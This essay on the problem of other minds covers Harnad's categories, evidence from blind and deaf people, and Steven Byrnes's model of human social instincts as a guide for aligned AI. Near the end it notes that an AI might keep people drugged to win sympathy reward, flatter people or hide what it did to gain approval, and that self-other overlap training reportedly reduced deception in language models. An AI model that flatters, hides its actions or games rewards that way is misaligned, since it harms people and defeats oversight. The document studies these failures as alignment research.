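A vet examining a dog can see it hold up one paw and flinch when she touches it, and an X-ray will show her the fracture, but she can't observe the pain itself. If she decides that the dog isn't suffering much, nothing that happens later will necessarily show whether she was right.

The problem of other minds is the question of how anyone can know what another being feels, or that it feels anything. For a learner, the difficulty lies in the teaching signal. When a child calls a mule a horse, an adult who can tell the two apart can correct her. But when an adult corrects her about what a dog feels, the adult is relying on the same outward evidence she used, such as the dog's paw and its flinch.

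### A category with nothing outside it

*Uncomplemented Categories, or, What is it Like to be a Bachelor?* (Harnad, 1987) uses mushroom picking to illustrate a related problem. Harnad was nervous about eating with some Soviet immigrants near Princeton who picked their own mushrooms. To learn which mushrooms are edible, a picker needs examples of poisonous ones too, and has to find features that separate the two. Harnad calls the poisonous ones the complement of the category. The complement includes only the local look-alikes, not everything else in the universe, and these may differ between Georgia in the Soviet Union and Georgia in the United States. A feature that had never failed the pickers at home might not rule out a deadly American species.

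Some categories have no complement, meaning that nothing falls outside them. Harnad invented the word "laylek" and pointed to people as examples, then to objects, and then added that all events, ideas and experiences are layleks too. His listeners couldn't form a concept of a laylek because he had given them no example of something that wasn't one.

Harnad thought a few familiar concepts have the same defect, such as what it is like to be awake, or to have any experience at all. Drowsiness and dreams don't supply the contrast, because a drowsy or dreaming person is still experiencing something, and nobody has ever experienced not feeling anything. Being a bachelor is different because, although Harnad had never been married, he could guess what marriage was like from similar experiences and from what married people told him. He might also marry one day and find out how good his guess was.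 He suspected that some old philosophical puzzles arise because people treat concepts that lack a contrast as if they were ordinary ones.

A patient who wakes from an anaesthetic learns from the clock and the surgeon that she has lost two hours, just as she would learn this about the patient in the next bed. She can't learn from this evidence what the hours were like, so she still doesn't know what it is to feel nothing.

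### Does the argument cover other people's feelings?

Harnad's examples concern a person's own experience, and the paper doesn't discuss pain or other minds. His argument doesn't apply even to a person's own pain, because anyone who has had a toothache has also spent time without one. The table extends his test to other beings.

| Category | Has the learner met cases outside it? | Who can tell whether a case belongs? |
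|---|---|---|
| Edible mushrooms | Yes, or a teacher has | Whoever eats one |
| One's own pain | Yes, whenever nothing hurts | The person herself |
| One's own experience of any kind | No | There is nothing to sort |
| Another being's pain | Probably, such as a contented dog | At most, the other being |
| Another being's experience of any kind | Probably, such as a stone | The other being, if it has any experience, and otherwise nobody |

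"In pain", said of others, therefore has a complement, since many animals are in pain and many aren't. A learner has very likely met both, but no one can reliably tell her which are which. This is a different problem from the one Harnad described, and more examples won't solve it if their labels are guesses.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that even the second row is as simple as it looks. Someone who privately names a feeling cannot independently check that she uses the name for the same feeling the next time. Children learn "hurt" from adults who say it when a child scrapes a knee and both can see the blood and hear the crying. A machine can also learn this public part of the concept.

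Harnad's own argument does apply to the bottom row, though indirectly. A person who says that a stone feels nothing has never been without feeling herself, so her idea of its absence is an extrapolation. A machine with no feelings would instead lack even one example of feeling, so it would have to learn everything about feelings from how other beings behave and what people say.

### Reasoning from one's own case

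The traditional answer to the problem of other minds is an argument from analogy. When I burn my hand, I snatch it away and cry out because it hurts. My neighbour touches the stove, snatches her hand away and cries out, so it probably hurts her too.

The usual objection to inferring what others feel by analogy with oneself is that it generalises from a single case. A defender can reply that people have similar nervous systems, just as frogs share a body plan, which let anatomists learn a good deal about frogs in general from the first few they dissected. This reply is reasonable for a neighbour and fairly good for a dog, but it gets weaker as the other body becomes less like one's own, so analogy helps least with the beings whose feelings are most in doubt.

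A machine that reasoned in this way would need feelings, some knowledge of what it does when it has them, and a body similar enough for the comparison to mean something. A robot that has only a falling health score, like Chen and Chen's simulated agent, could reason from its own case, but it would be entitled to conclude only that the neighbour has a falling score. A machine with no feelings has nothing to start from. It could borrow other people's first cases, by learning how thousands of people move and sound when they say that something hurts, and then look for the same signs in a baby. That may work well, but it is an argument from testimony, and it depends on the speakers having meant what they said. (An agent could also read others' feelings through its own reactions to them, which is a separate proposal because the reaction stands in for the inference.)

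### Pain as the best explanation

Doctors diagnosed infections long before anyone had seen a bacterium, because an infection was the best explanation of the symptoms. Pain can be an explanation of the same sort. It accounts for why the dog limps, leaves its food and growls when someone reaches for the paw, and why all of this stops after a painkiller. The reasoning resembles the inference of goals from motion, and it can be written in the same terms:

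P(pain | behaviour) / P(no pain | behaviour) = [P(behaviour | pain) / P(behaviour | no pain)] × [P(pain) / P(no pain)]

Suppose a dog in pain guards its paw 80% of the time, and a dog that isn't in pain guards it 10% of the time. If pain and no pain were equally likely beforehand, a dog seen guarding its paw is eight times as likely to be in pain as not, which is a probability of 89%.

Besides being healthy or in pain, the dog might have nerves that detect the damage and make it guard the paw without the dog feeling anything. If this alternative also predicts guarding 80% of the time, the ratio in the square brackets is 1, and the observation doesn't change the odds between felt pain and unfelt damage. Further observations won't help as long as both explanations predict them equally well.

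One way to choose between felt pain and unfelt damage is to look for behaviour on which the two explanations differ. This is better than arguing that unfelt damage is the less economical explanation because this kind of damage usually hurts in people, which is the argument from analogy again. Withdrawal is poor evidence of feeling, since people pull their hands back from a hot pan before they feel the burn. But feeling does seem to affect how people decide whether a reward is worth putting up with a sore knee. If an animal makes similar trade-offs, felt pain should be somewhat more likely, though how much more depends on whether feeling plays the same part in that animal as in people.

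This answer demands much less of a machine. The machine needs a model of hidden states and their effects, and it can compare explanations without having felt anything. But it also needs the last term of the formula, the odds before anyone has looked at the behaviour. For dogs, most people's starting odds are high enough that the exact value hardly matters. For an insect or another machine, reasonable people start from very different odds, and the program will take its starting odds from its designers or its training text.

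### Seeing anger in a face

The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi reject the first two answers' shared assumption that feelings are hidden behind behaviour and that observers must infer them. On their account, called direct social perception, people often see that someone is angry without first noticing a clenched jaw and then inferring a cause. The expression is part of the anger, so seeing it is a way of seeing the anger, much as someone who sees the front of a house sees the house. Zahavi does not claim that people experience another person's anger in the way they experience their own.

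If they are right, the teaching signal that seems to be missing is partly there. For example, a father who says "Careful, she's cross" is correcting his son about something they can both see.

But the account suits anger better than pain. A person with a migraine may show no sign of it, and an actor can wince convincingly without one. Heider and Simmel's viewers readily described triangles as though they had feelings and intentions, and for many people the impression is as immediate as it is with a face. So an immediate impression of a feeling doesn't guarantee that the feeling exists. Gallagher and Zahavi can answer that ordinary perception also makes mistakes, as when a straight stick looks bent in water. But anyone can check the stick by taking it out of the water and laying a ruler along it, and there may be no comparable way to check whether a person who looks calm and says she is calm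 really is.

A machine would need perceptual training that made it sensitive to expressions in context. Gallagher's version stresses interaction, so it would probably also require a body that can respond to the other person. The machine isn't explicitly required to have feelings of its own. A network that labels a face "angry" in one step easily meets the requirement that no inference be involved, but its standard for anger comes from the people who labelled the faces.

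### Stories about seeing, told to people who never have

The analogy account relies on the learner's own experience, while the direct perception account relies on access to other people's expressions. Some people grow up without one of these inputs, so researchers can test how much their understanding of other minds depends on it.

Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned the brains of congenitally blind and sighted adults as they listened to stories. In the first experiment, participants answered true/false questions about the stories. Some stories concerned what somebody thought, and others concerned physical representations such as photographs, which, like beliefs, can be out of date or wrong. In the second experiment, participants judged whether each story was positive or negative. These stories were about beliefs people had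 formed by seeing or by hearing, about bodily sensations such as hunger, or about no people at all.

Blind and sighted adults used the same set of brain regions for stories about beliefs, including the temporoparietal junction, an area towards the back of each side of the brain. In both groups, these regions responded more to beliefs than to photographs or bodily sensations. The responses to beliefs based on seeing were also similar between the groups. Bedny and colleagues concluded that the system develops from innate factors and from experience that the brain represents abstractly, without reference to a particular sense.

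In a later study, *Thinking about Seeing*, Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014) tested whether the brain also keeps track of how another person came to know something. Nine congenitally blind and 13 sighted people heard stories about someone seeing or hearing something (Scientific American, *A Blind Person Understands The Way A Sighted Friend “Sees” The World*). The researchers reported that activity in the temporoparietal junction distinguished between the two sources, including in the blind participants, who have no experience of sight.

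These results count against the simplest form of the analogy argument, because a person who has never seen anything can still reason about what others see. But blind adults can use their other senses to interpret what they are told about sight, as they can with colour, much as Harnad's bachelor could use similar experiences to interpret what he was told about marriage.

The regions responded less to stories about bodily sensations than to stories about beliefs. The studies therefore show that the concept of belief survives without sight, but they don't show the same for the concept of pain. A similar pattern of activity also doesn't prove that two people have the same concept.

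Sight does seem to make the learning quicker. In *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023) compared 17 blind with 114 sighted children and teenagers. (Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want and feel.) The blind children's brain responses had the same overall pattern but were weaker. Twelve of them and 21 sighted children also answered questions about 20 short stories read aloud, and the blind children did slightly worse.

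Much of the earlier evidence comes from false-belief tests, in which a child predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will do or expect. Many of these tests use pictures, which puts blind children at a disadvantage. Richardson and colleagues describe one study that used touch and sound instead. Children heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending and had to say what an absent friend would expect on hearing the beginning. Sighted children reliably passed such tests at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7. The delay may last longer for some children. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested children aged 7 to 10. The 23 who were totally blind had lower false-belief scores than the 60 with normal sight, and the 33 who were legally blind scored in between. The size of the gap depended on the children's verbal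 ability.

### A language with few words for thinking

A deaf child in a hearing family has the opposite experience. She sees the faces and gestures around her but misses most of the conversation. Until the late 1970s, Nicaragua had no schools for deaf children, and most of them grew up without a language. When the authorities brought them together at a school in Managua, they created their own sign language. The early version had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. Later groups of children added to the language, but the first signers were slow to adopt the additions.

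Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested eight signers from the first group and ten from the second in 2001 and again in 2003. They recorded how often participants used signs for mental states and gave them a false-belief test that required very little language. According to Scientific American, participants saw pictures of two boys who put a toy under a bed. One boy leaves, and the other moves the toy. Participants then chose between two endings, one in which the returning boy looks under the bed and one in which he looks in the new place.

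The adults who had learned the early form of the language used few mental-state signs and did not show an understanding of false belief when tested. Over the two years, those whose language developed also improved on the test. Pyers and Senghas concluded that learning language contributes something that social experience alone does not, since the first signers had lived among other people for decades. Their best evidence is the improvement over time, because it was measured in the same people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary. Signers who learned new signs for thinking presumably did so in conversations about what people think, and those conversations may have helped as much as the signs.

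In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) tested four homesigners, deaf adults who have never learned a conventional language and communicate through their own gestures. The comparison groups were six signers from the first Managua group and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. Each participant chose a plate of four cookies over plates of one and two, then discovered that the four cookies were fake. They then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose and earned a small sum for a correct answer. A second test used a matchbox containing a key.

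| Group | Passed the cookie test | Passed the matchbox test |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-group signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Spanish speakers with little schooling | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Everyone who failed the cookie test predicted that the newcomer would take the two real cookies, as if she already knew about the fakes. Yet all the homesigners could say what a person sitting opposite them saw. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar contrast in a larger study of 35 deaf young people in Peru. All but one passed a test about a photograph that no longer matched the scene, but only seven passed one false-belief measure and 11 passed the other.

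People may therefore learn what others see from a lifetime of watching them, but not what others wrongly believe. Five of the six signers had taken an earlier version of the test, and ten more years of social life had not improved their performance. This conclusion is less certain because about half of the Spanish speakers failed too, although they had used a full language since birth. Schooling may also matter, or the game may have been harder to follow than it looks.

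Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, objects to treating such failures as evidence of a poor understanding of minds. Homesigners make sure that a listener is looking before they gesture, and they repeat or change a gesture if the listener hasn't understood. It is hard to see how they could do this without some grasp of what other people know. The objection is strong because the tests show that language helps people with one particular kind of reasoning, not that people without language have no concept of another mind.

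The evidence also concerns beliefs, which are easier to check than pains. The boy eventually walks to the bed or to the new place, so the learner finds out whether she predicted correctly. *Deafness, Thought-Bubbles and Theory of Mind Development* (Wellman and Peterson, 2013) reports a study of 43 deaf children in which those trained with thought bubbles showed better false-belief understanding than those in two comparison conditions. A thought bubble shows a character's belief, and the teacher knows what to draw because the story establishes what the character believes. A teacher could also draw a thought bubble showing a fish in pain, but nothing the fish did next would settle whether it felt pain.

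### The agent meets an octopus

Harnad's paper also describes a machine that sorts pictures of trees from pictures of animals. It draws a line across the lower part of each shape and answers "animal" if the line crosses two or more legs. This works until it gets a picture of a stork standing on one leg. Anyone who knows what a stork is can then correct the machine, and it can look for a better feature.

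Suppose a hypothetical agent has learned to recognise pain from four mammals. It registers whether an animal cries or grimaces and whether it protects an injured part of its body. One set of pain labels comes from people who judged the animals' faces and voices in short clips, and the other comes from vets who had examined the animals.

| Training case | Cries or grimaces | Protects an injury | Viewers' label | Vets' label |
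|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog with a broken leg | Yes | Yes | Pain | Pain |
| Dog asleep | No | No | No pain | No pain |
| Dog whining for its dinner | Yes | No | Pain | No pain |
| Rabbit hiding a wound | No | Yes | No pain | Pain |

An agent trained on the viewers' labels learns that crying or grimacing means pain, while one trained on the vets' labels learns to look for a protected injury. Each agrees perfectly with its teachers. Both are then shown an octopus that has curled its other arms around a wounded one. The octopus makes no sound and cannot grimace, so the first agent answers "no pain", but the second answers "pain" because the wound is protected. The vets had better information than the viewers, but it was about injuries in mammals. No vet can correct either agent about the octopus the way a birdwatcher could correct the machine about the stork.

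Next, the agents meet a robot that cradles a damaged arm because an engineer programmed it to keep weight off broken parts. The robot has the same two features as the octopus, so the second agent answers "pain" again. Trainers who find this absurd could add a third feature, whether the body is alive, and a few examples of damaged robots labelled "no pain". The agent would then learn that pain requires a protected injury in a living body, and it would answer "pain" for the octopus but not for the robot. If the trainers had labelled the robots "pain" instead, the agent would have learned to ignore whether the body was alive. If they had added a feature for having a backbone and examples of injured crabs labelled "no pain", the agent would probably have answered "no pain" for the octopus too.

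In Harnad's terms, the trainers have filled in the complement. But they classed robots as things that feel nothing because they already believed this, not because of an observed result, such as somebody falling ill after eating a toadstool. An agent that kept a separate rule for each set of labels could at least detect that the rules give the same answer for the dog with the broken leg and different answers for the octopus. It could then report its uncertainty and ask for a person's judgement before doing anything that might hurt the octopus.

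## Linking learned concepts to innate social reactions

An agent could correctly conclude that an octopus is in pain and still not care. People often care, at least when they like the sufferer. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has a hypothesis about how a thought about someone else comes to trigger sympathy, pride or spite. He offers it as a possible model for AI that cares about people. He set out the main version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and a 2026 preprint with the same title still presents it as a sketch.

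The hypothesis concerns affective grounding. Byrnes assumes that people have concepts of one another and asks how those concepts get connected to inborn reactions.

### "She thinks I'm stupid"

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with random connections and builds all of a person's concepts from experience. The steering subsystem, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that genes specify. These circuits make food rewarding when a person is hungry and make pain unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks they also produce the basic social reactions. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* endorses this division and predicts that it will be useful for AI safety.

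In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, saying something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid. He attributes the sting of the remark to an inborn drive to feel liked and admired. One of his reasons is that children crave admiration from a very young age, even when it brings them no obvious benefit. Another is that he would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thought highly of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more for him.

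But the genes can't contain anything about Rita. Byrnes's knowledge of her, of politics and of what remarks imply is a learned, unlabeled pattern of brain activity. He compares it to database entries like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genes can't connect the right pattern to the sting, because they can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent an insult from Rita. A learning process could find the connection, but only if something produced a teaching signal.

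Harnad asked what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Byrnes's account requires less, since a concept only has to be connected well enough to trigger a suitable reaction. If Byrnes feels hurt because he thinks Rita despises him, but she meant no insult, he has misunderstood her. The link between the thought and the feeling has still worked normally.

### How a gosling finds its mother

Byrnes first tries out his approach on imprinting. Goslings follow whatever suitable object they see during a critical period 13 to 16 hours after hatching. This is normally their mother, but it can be a boot or a box.

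Byrnes suggests that a simple detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly mother-like. During the critical period, the detector's output serves as the teaching signal for a predictor, a small learning circuit that also receives detailed information about what the gosling sees. The predictor adjusts its connections until it responds strongly to the particular goose the gosling has been seeing. Then the teaching signal stops permanently, and the predictor stops changing. A fixed pathway carries the predictor's output to the steering subsystem, which rewards the gosling for looking at the goose, staying close to it and planning to get closer.

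The genes therefore specify a crude detector, a predictor and where the predictor's output goes. They don't need to specify what the mother looks like or where the brain will store her appearance. Under Taddeo and Floridi's zero semantic commitment condition, this still counts as innatism, though the detector contains far less than the concept the gosling learns. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether the account is correct.

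It also isn't obvious how a detector that accepts boots could train anything more accurate than itself. Jacob Cannell, another writer on brain-inspired AI, has a similar proposal, in which a crude innate detector serves as a "proxy" for the concept the brain has to find. In an exchange with Byrnes, he compared this to training a program to recognise cats using labels from a poor cat detector, when only a fifth of the pictures show cats. Many of the labels will be wrong. Cannell suggests combining the labels with the brain's general model of what things look like. The program would learn to accept only pictures that the detector would probably label as cats and that resemble the cats in its training pictures. It could then reject a stuffed toy that the detector would have accepted.

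This would help a gosling that saw its mother often and a boot once, but not one that saw only the boot, since it would have no better example to learn from. Cannell and Byrnes both hope that the same method could ground concepts of other people's emotions, with facial expressions and tones of voice as the proxies. They disagree mostly about anatomy. Cannell asked why the proxy couldn't sit in the amygdala with the learned model. Byrnes replied that the amygdala's visual inputs have passed through partly random connections. A learning circuit can adapt to such scrambled inputs, but a detector with fixed wiring can't.

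### Spiders, strangers and daydreams

Byrnes's 2024 account of human social reactions has four ingredients. The first is a set of crude inborn detectors. People seem to have detectors for spiders, which centipedes also set off, and for other people's faces, voices and ways of walking. Byrnes proposes that any of the detectors for people can turn on a single signal, the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, where a conspecific is a member of the same species. He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals behave differently towards their own kind.

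The second ingredient is a set of predictors that learn from the detectors. A standard learning rule for a circuit of this kind is

change in a connection = learning rate × (teaching signal − output) × activity of the input

If a spider detector fires and the predictor's output is too low, the connections from whatever the person is thinking about get stronger. Eventually the thought of a spider alone produces an output that can set off the bodily reaction. This is why someone can jump on hearing that there is a spider behind them. In the same way, the conspecific flag can turn on when a person just thinks of a friend.

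Predictors can also calm a reaction. Byrnes gives the example of a small child who is frightened by default when a strange adult comes close. If the adult stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the child's predictors learn to predict safety, and the steering subsystem follows that prediction the next time the child meets that adult.

The third ingredient is control over attention and learning. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider runs across the floor. The rule above would strengthen the connection between Taylor Swift and fear. Byrnes thinks two things prevent this. The detector forces the person's attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and the predictor's learning rate is zero unless the person is attending to what they see. An imagined spider can therefore trigger the predictor without retraining it.

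### A punch in someone else's stomach

Byrnes (2022) proposes how one person's brain might register what another person feels. A predictor first learns to trigger a cringe at the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates a different pattern in the world model, but the two patterns presumably overlap, so the second thought should trigger a weaker cringe.

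In an invented example, the thoughts "my stomach" and "his stomach" each activate ten units, six of which are shared. Each unit in "my stomach" has a connection of 0.1 to the predictor, and the four units found only in "his stomach" have connections of 0. The cringe is then 1.0 for a punch to one's own stomach and 0.6 for a punch to someone else's.

The predictor keeps learning, which causes a problem. A person who watches someone else get punched isn't hit, so the teaching signal is 0 and the cringe of 0.6 counts as an error. With a learning rate of 0.05, the predictor changes as follows.

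| Punches to others watched so far | Cringe at a punch to one's own stomach | Cringe at a punch to his |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.15 |

The next punch to the person's own stomach would raise the first figure again. With enough experience of both, the predictor would respond fully when the person is punched and not at all when someone else is.

Byrnes rejects what he calls empathy by default, the idea that people automatically care about others because thinking about others resembles thinking about oneself. According to *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025), the brain soon unlearns a desire unless it reflects a lasting pattern in the rewards a person receives.

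The same argument applies to self-other overlap, a method researchers have tried on language models. They train a model so that its internal activity is more alike when it processes text about itself and text about someone else, and they report that this reduces deception. In the example above, this would be like raising the number of shared units from six to nine. An agent that kept learning from its own rewards would tend to undo the change, because it is useful to know whose stomach is in danger. This is less of a problem for a language model whose weights stay fixed after training, since it can't unlearn the change. But a model that deceives people less doesn't necessarily care about them, so the experiments don't show that overlap produces concern.

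Byrnes's own solution is to stop the learning at the right moment. In 2022 he suggested only that the steering subsystem might withhold corrections when a feeling was somebody else's. The 2024 version adds a mechanism, his fourth ingredient. When the conspecific flag turns on, it briefly draws attention away from the person's own bodily sensations. The cortex's concepts of bodily feelings can then take on whatever state fits the person's other thoughts. If those thoughts are about Zoe, and Zoe looks tense, the concept of tension becomes active.

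Byrnes uses the example of a tyrannical boss, Zoe, to show that the brain can distinguish her feelings from his own. He proposes two predictors of physiological arousal, the state in which the heart speeds up and the body gets ready to act. One uses visual input and learns that conversations with Zoe are stressful for him. The other uses concepts of bodily feelings and learns only while he is attending to his own body. It learns the rather trivial fact that feeling tense goes with being tense. If Zoe walks in looking cheerful, only the first predictor responds. If she looks tense, the second also responds, because of how she seems to feel.

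Byrnes calls this readout a transient empathetic simulation. It is involuntary and lasts a fraction of a second, whereas ordinary empathy often takes effort and lasts longer. He concedes that "simulation" may be too strong a word for a learned association between Zoe and stress. The readout can be wrong because it depends on how Zoe seems from the outside.

The steering subsystem has built-in signals for arousal, pain and body temperature, but no built-in reaction to saxophones, so it can't use the information that Zoe is looking at one. Byrnes concludes that inborn social reactions can respond directly only to what others seem to feel, not to what they see or think. Rita's low opinion of him therefore has to reach the steering subsystem as displeasure.

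### Compassion and spite

What happens next depends on what Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit. He describes it in words and diagrams, but a simple formula gives the main idea:

reward = c × f × a × p

Here c is 1 if the conspecific flag is on and 0 if it is off, and p is how pleased (positive) or displeased (negative) the other person seems. The friend-enemy value, f, is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. The jump in arousal on noticing the other person, a, reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. The numbers below are invented, and the flag is on in every case.

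| What the person notices | f | a | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boss looks pleased | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A neighbour looks pleased | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| The boss looks miserable | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| A hated rival looks pleased | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| A hated rival looks miserable | −0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.20 |

If a boss and a neighbour are equally friendly, the boss's moods still matter more because more depends on her. A rival's misery is rewarding because the friend-enemy value reverses the sign of the reaction. The same readout of another person's feelings can therefore lead to kindness or cruelty.

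Byrnes largely leaves open how the brain sets the friend-enemy value. One influence may be whether good things happen when the person is around, such as being given food when hungry. He also doubts that arousal only multiplies the reward, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

Byrnes thinks the circuit meant to explain compassion also explains why Rita's remark hurts. Eye contact turns on the conspecific flag, and a person who makes eye contact is usually thinking about whoever they are looking at, so the circuit is most active when the other person's feelings are likely to be about oneself. Over many such moments, a child learns to want other people to be pleased with her as well as pleased in general. The circuit doesn't distinguish contempt for the listener from grief about something else, so the child has to learn the difference by tracking which thoughts come just before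 which rewards.

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes names four kinds of reward that the circuit can produce. Sympathy reward makes people want their friends to be happy, and approval reward makes them want their friends to think well of them. The corresponding rewards for enemies are schadenfreude, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering, and provocation, which makes them want to pick fights.

### People who aren't in the room

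When a person reads in a text message that a friend abroad has broken her leg, they see no face and hear no voice, so none of the inborn detectors fires. On Byrnes's account, the thought of the friend activates a predictor that learned from earlier meetings, and the predictor turns on the conspecific flag. The rest of the circuit then works much as it would if the friend were present, and the person feels bad.

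Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain why the concern doesn't wear off. If the brain issued a negative reward only when a spider was in view, someone who saw one and then shut their eyes would feel better at once and learn that a spider out of sight is harmless. To avoid this, the brain has to recognise the resemblance between seeing a spider and thinking about a hidden one before it issues the reward, so that the thought is itself unpleasant. Likewise, thinking about the friend's leg produces a genuine negative reward, so the brain still treats her pain as bad after further learning. Presumably the predictor doesn't unlearn its response either, because its learning rate is zero when no detector is directing attention to a real person.

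In this way, the hypothesis extends affective grounding to beings known only by description. A charity's letter about a hungry child can produce concern if it reminds the recipient of children they have met, even if the child, like Maria, doesn't exist. The reaction needn't grow with the number of victims. When a reader asked Byrnes about this, he replied that a news report of a distant earthquake is several steps removed from the signals that trained the circuit, whereas a speaker with stage fright can see every face in the audience.

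Byrnes thinks that general moral principles get some of their appeal in the same way. When people consider the principle that no sentient being should suffer, it seems right to them, which he attributes largely to sympathy reward and approval reward. This may explain why many people find the principle attractive, but it doesn't explain how they work out which beings it covers.

### Enemies, teddy bears and bees

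*Social drives 1* lists several ways the circuit can fail to respond to someone who is suffering. An observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, or may see her as an enemy, as unimportant, or as better off than she is. He may also think of her in a way that doesn't turn on the conspecific flag, for instance by concentrating on a deformity instead of her face, or by regarding her as an automaton. Byrnes links these failures to dehumanisation, as in people's indifference to the suffering of slaves.

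Seeing a friend suffer causes a negative reward, which the observer can stop by helping her or, often with less effort, by looking away. People can also persuade themselves that the sufferer is an enemy or is really fine. Byrnes finds it harder to explain why anyone keeps paying attention. He suggests that people want others to see them as compassionate, that anxiety holds their attention, and that they have other social drives, such as love. A machine with the same reward circuit would have the same incentive to look away, and perhaps fewer of the motives that stop people from doing so.

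The opposite error is to respond to something that has no feelings, such as a teddy bear. Byrnes's example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes also speculates, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), that until around 1300–800 BC, realistic images generally "seemed alive" to adults in the Near East and triggered their social reactions.

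Calling these cases errors assumes that someone already knows which beings have feelings that matter. In *Notes*, an error is a response that differs from what the designers hoped for, and Byrnes says he isn't making a philosophical claim about whose feelings matter. He also describes how someone who has always thought of bees as automatons may come to care about them after reading a blog post or because their friends do. The circuit can't show whether this change is a correction or a mistake.

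The wounded octopus would do badly under this arrangement. It has no human face, voice or gait, so a person would have to learn to see it as a being with feelings. Byrnes is inclined to think that a future AI should care specifically about people and treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. The AI's treatment of the octopus would then depend on what people believed about octopuses.

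### How much of this is established?

Byrnes is less confident about the more specific parts of his account. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes the grounding problem, the inborn detectors and the predictors as rock-solid in his own mind. He feels "pretty good" about the control of attention and the readout of other people's feelings. The compassion/spite circuit is much more speculative, and he calls it oversimplified at best.

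Nobody has found the circuit, but Byrnes guesses that the conspecific flag is in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus. UCLA Health reports on a mouse study in which this area appeared to be a general hub for caring behaviour, including parenting and comforting other adults. Both activities released dopamine in part of the brain's reward system. This fits the idea that old, inborn circuits make helping rewarding. But the flag should also turn on when an animal meets a rival, so evidence about care supports only part of the hypothesis.

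Rats provide similarly indirect support. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed other rats from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. He concedes that this behavior doesn't require a readout of the other rat's feelings, because rats might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

Human experiments may not settle the matter soon. A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested measuring activity in people's brow and cheek muscles while prompts drew attention alternately to the admirable and blameworthy sides of one person. If the friend-enemy value switches back and forth, the two expressions should alternate rather than mix. Byrnes replied that he could easily explain either result, since nobody knows exactly what a participant is thinking or how facial expressions relate to the underlying signals. That flexibility makes the theory's fit with everyday experience weak evidence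 for it. He would rather trace neurons, for example by finding the inborn face detector and then examining each group of cells it sends signals to.

The claim that the brain learns its concepts from scratch is also disputed. If Bedny is right about infants' early concepts of cause and agent, the genes could attach some social reactions directly to those concepts, and the grounding problem would be smaller than Byrnes thinks. Byrnes acknowledges in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that the problem's difficulty could be taken as a reason to reject learning from scratch. But even with an inborn concept of an agent, the brain would still have to connect that concept to Rita's remark about politics.

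A reader of that post proposed a compromise in which reactions attach to concepts in stages. An infant who responds to eyes and voices would first learn what an agent is, then who belongs to the group, and only later what it means for a rival to win a trophy. This would be compatible with either view of what infants start with.

### Building the circuit into a machine

Byrnes is thinking of a future AI that learns continually from rewards, as he believes the brain does, rather than of today's language models. Its designers would write the reward function, which would serve as the steering subsystem. In *Notes*, he considers three ways to connect that function to the AI's learned concepts of feelings.

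The designers could give the AI emotions of its own and let it learn to recognise them in others, as he says people do. They could let it watch many hours of video, then search its world model for concepts of human emotions and label them by hand. Or they could try to write the concepts themselves, which he thinks probably makes no sense, because most of the work is in connecting a concept such as grief to everything people say and do. He currently leans towards labelling. With labelling, the teaching signal would come from programmers instead of the AI's own states, so an AI could react to human pain without having been in a similar state.

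Copying the human circuit exactly would also copy human spite. One remedy is to keep the friend-enemy value positive for everyone, but Byrnes points out that leaving out an emotion could interfere with the readout. If the AI uses its own concepts to recognise feelings, and it never feels anger, it may fail to notice that somebody is angry. He suggests that it might need such emotions at a very low level, or only during training.

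Sympathy could go wrong even if the readout worked perfectly. It rewards an AI for making people feel good, and a very capable AI might do this by keeping everyone drugged. Byrnes thinks approval reward counteracts this in people. People want to be the sort of person that those they admire would admire, so most wouldn't drug a friend against her will. But an AI that wants approval can also get it by flattering people or hiding what it has done. Byrnes thinks the right balance between sympathy and approval probably exists, but he doesn't know what it is. He says he has no great plan for controlling what such an AI would want, and he expects even his favourite approach to fail.

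### When the concepts change

The predictor always sends its output to the same place, but the concepts that supply its inputs keep changing. A reader of *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* raised this as a problem for the gosling. The predictor stops changing after the critical period, while the gosling's brain keeps learning. If the pattern that stood for its mother gradually comes to stand for something else, the gosling will follow the wrong thing. The reader thought the danger would be greater for an AI that learned quickly.

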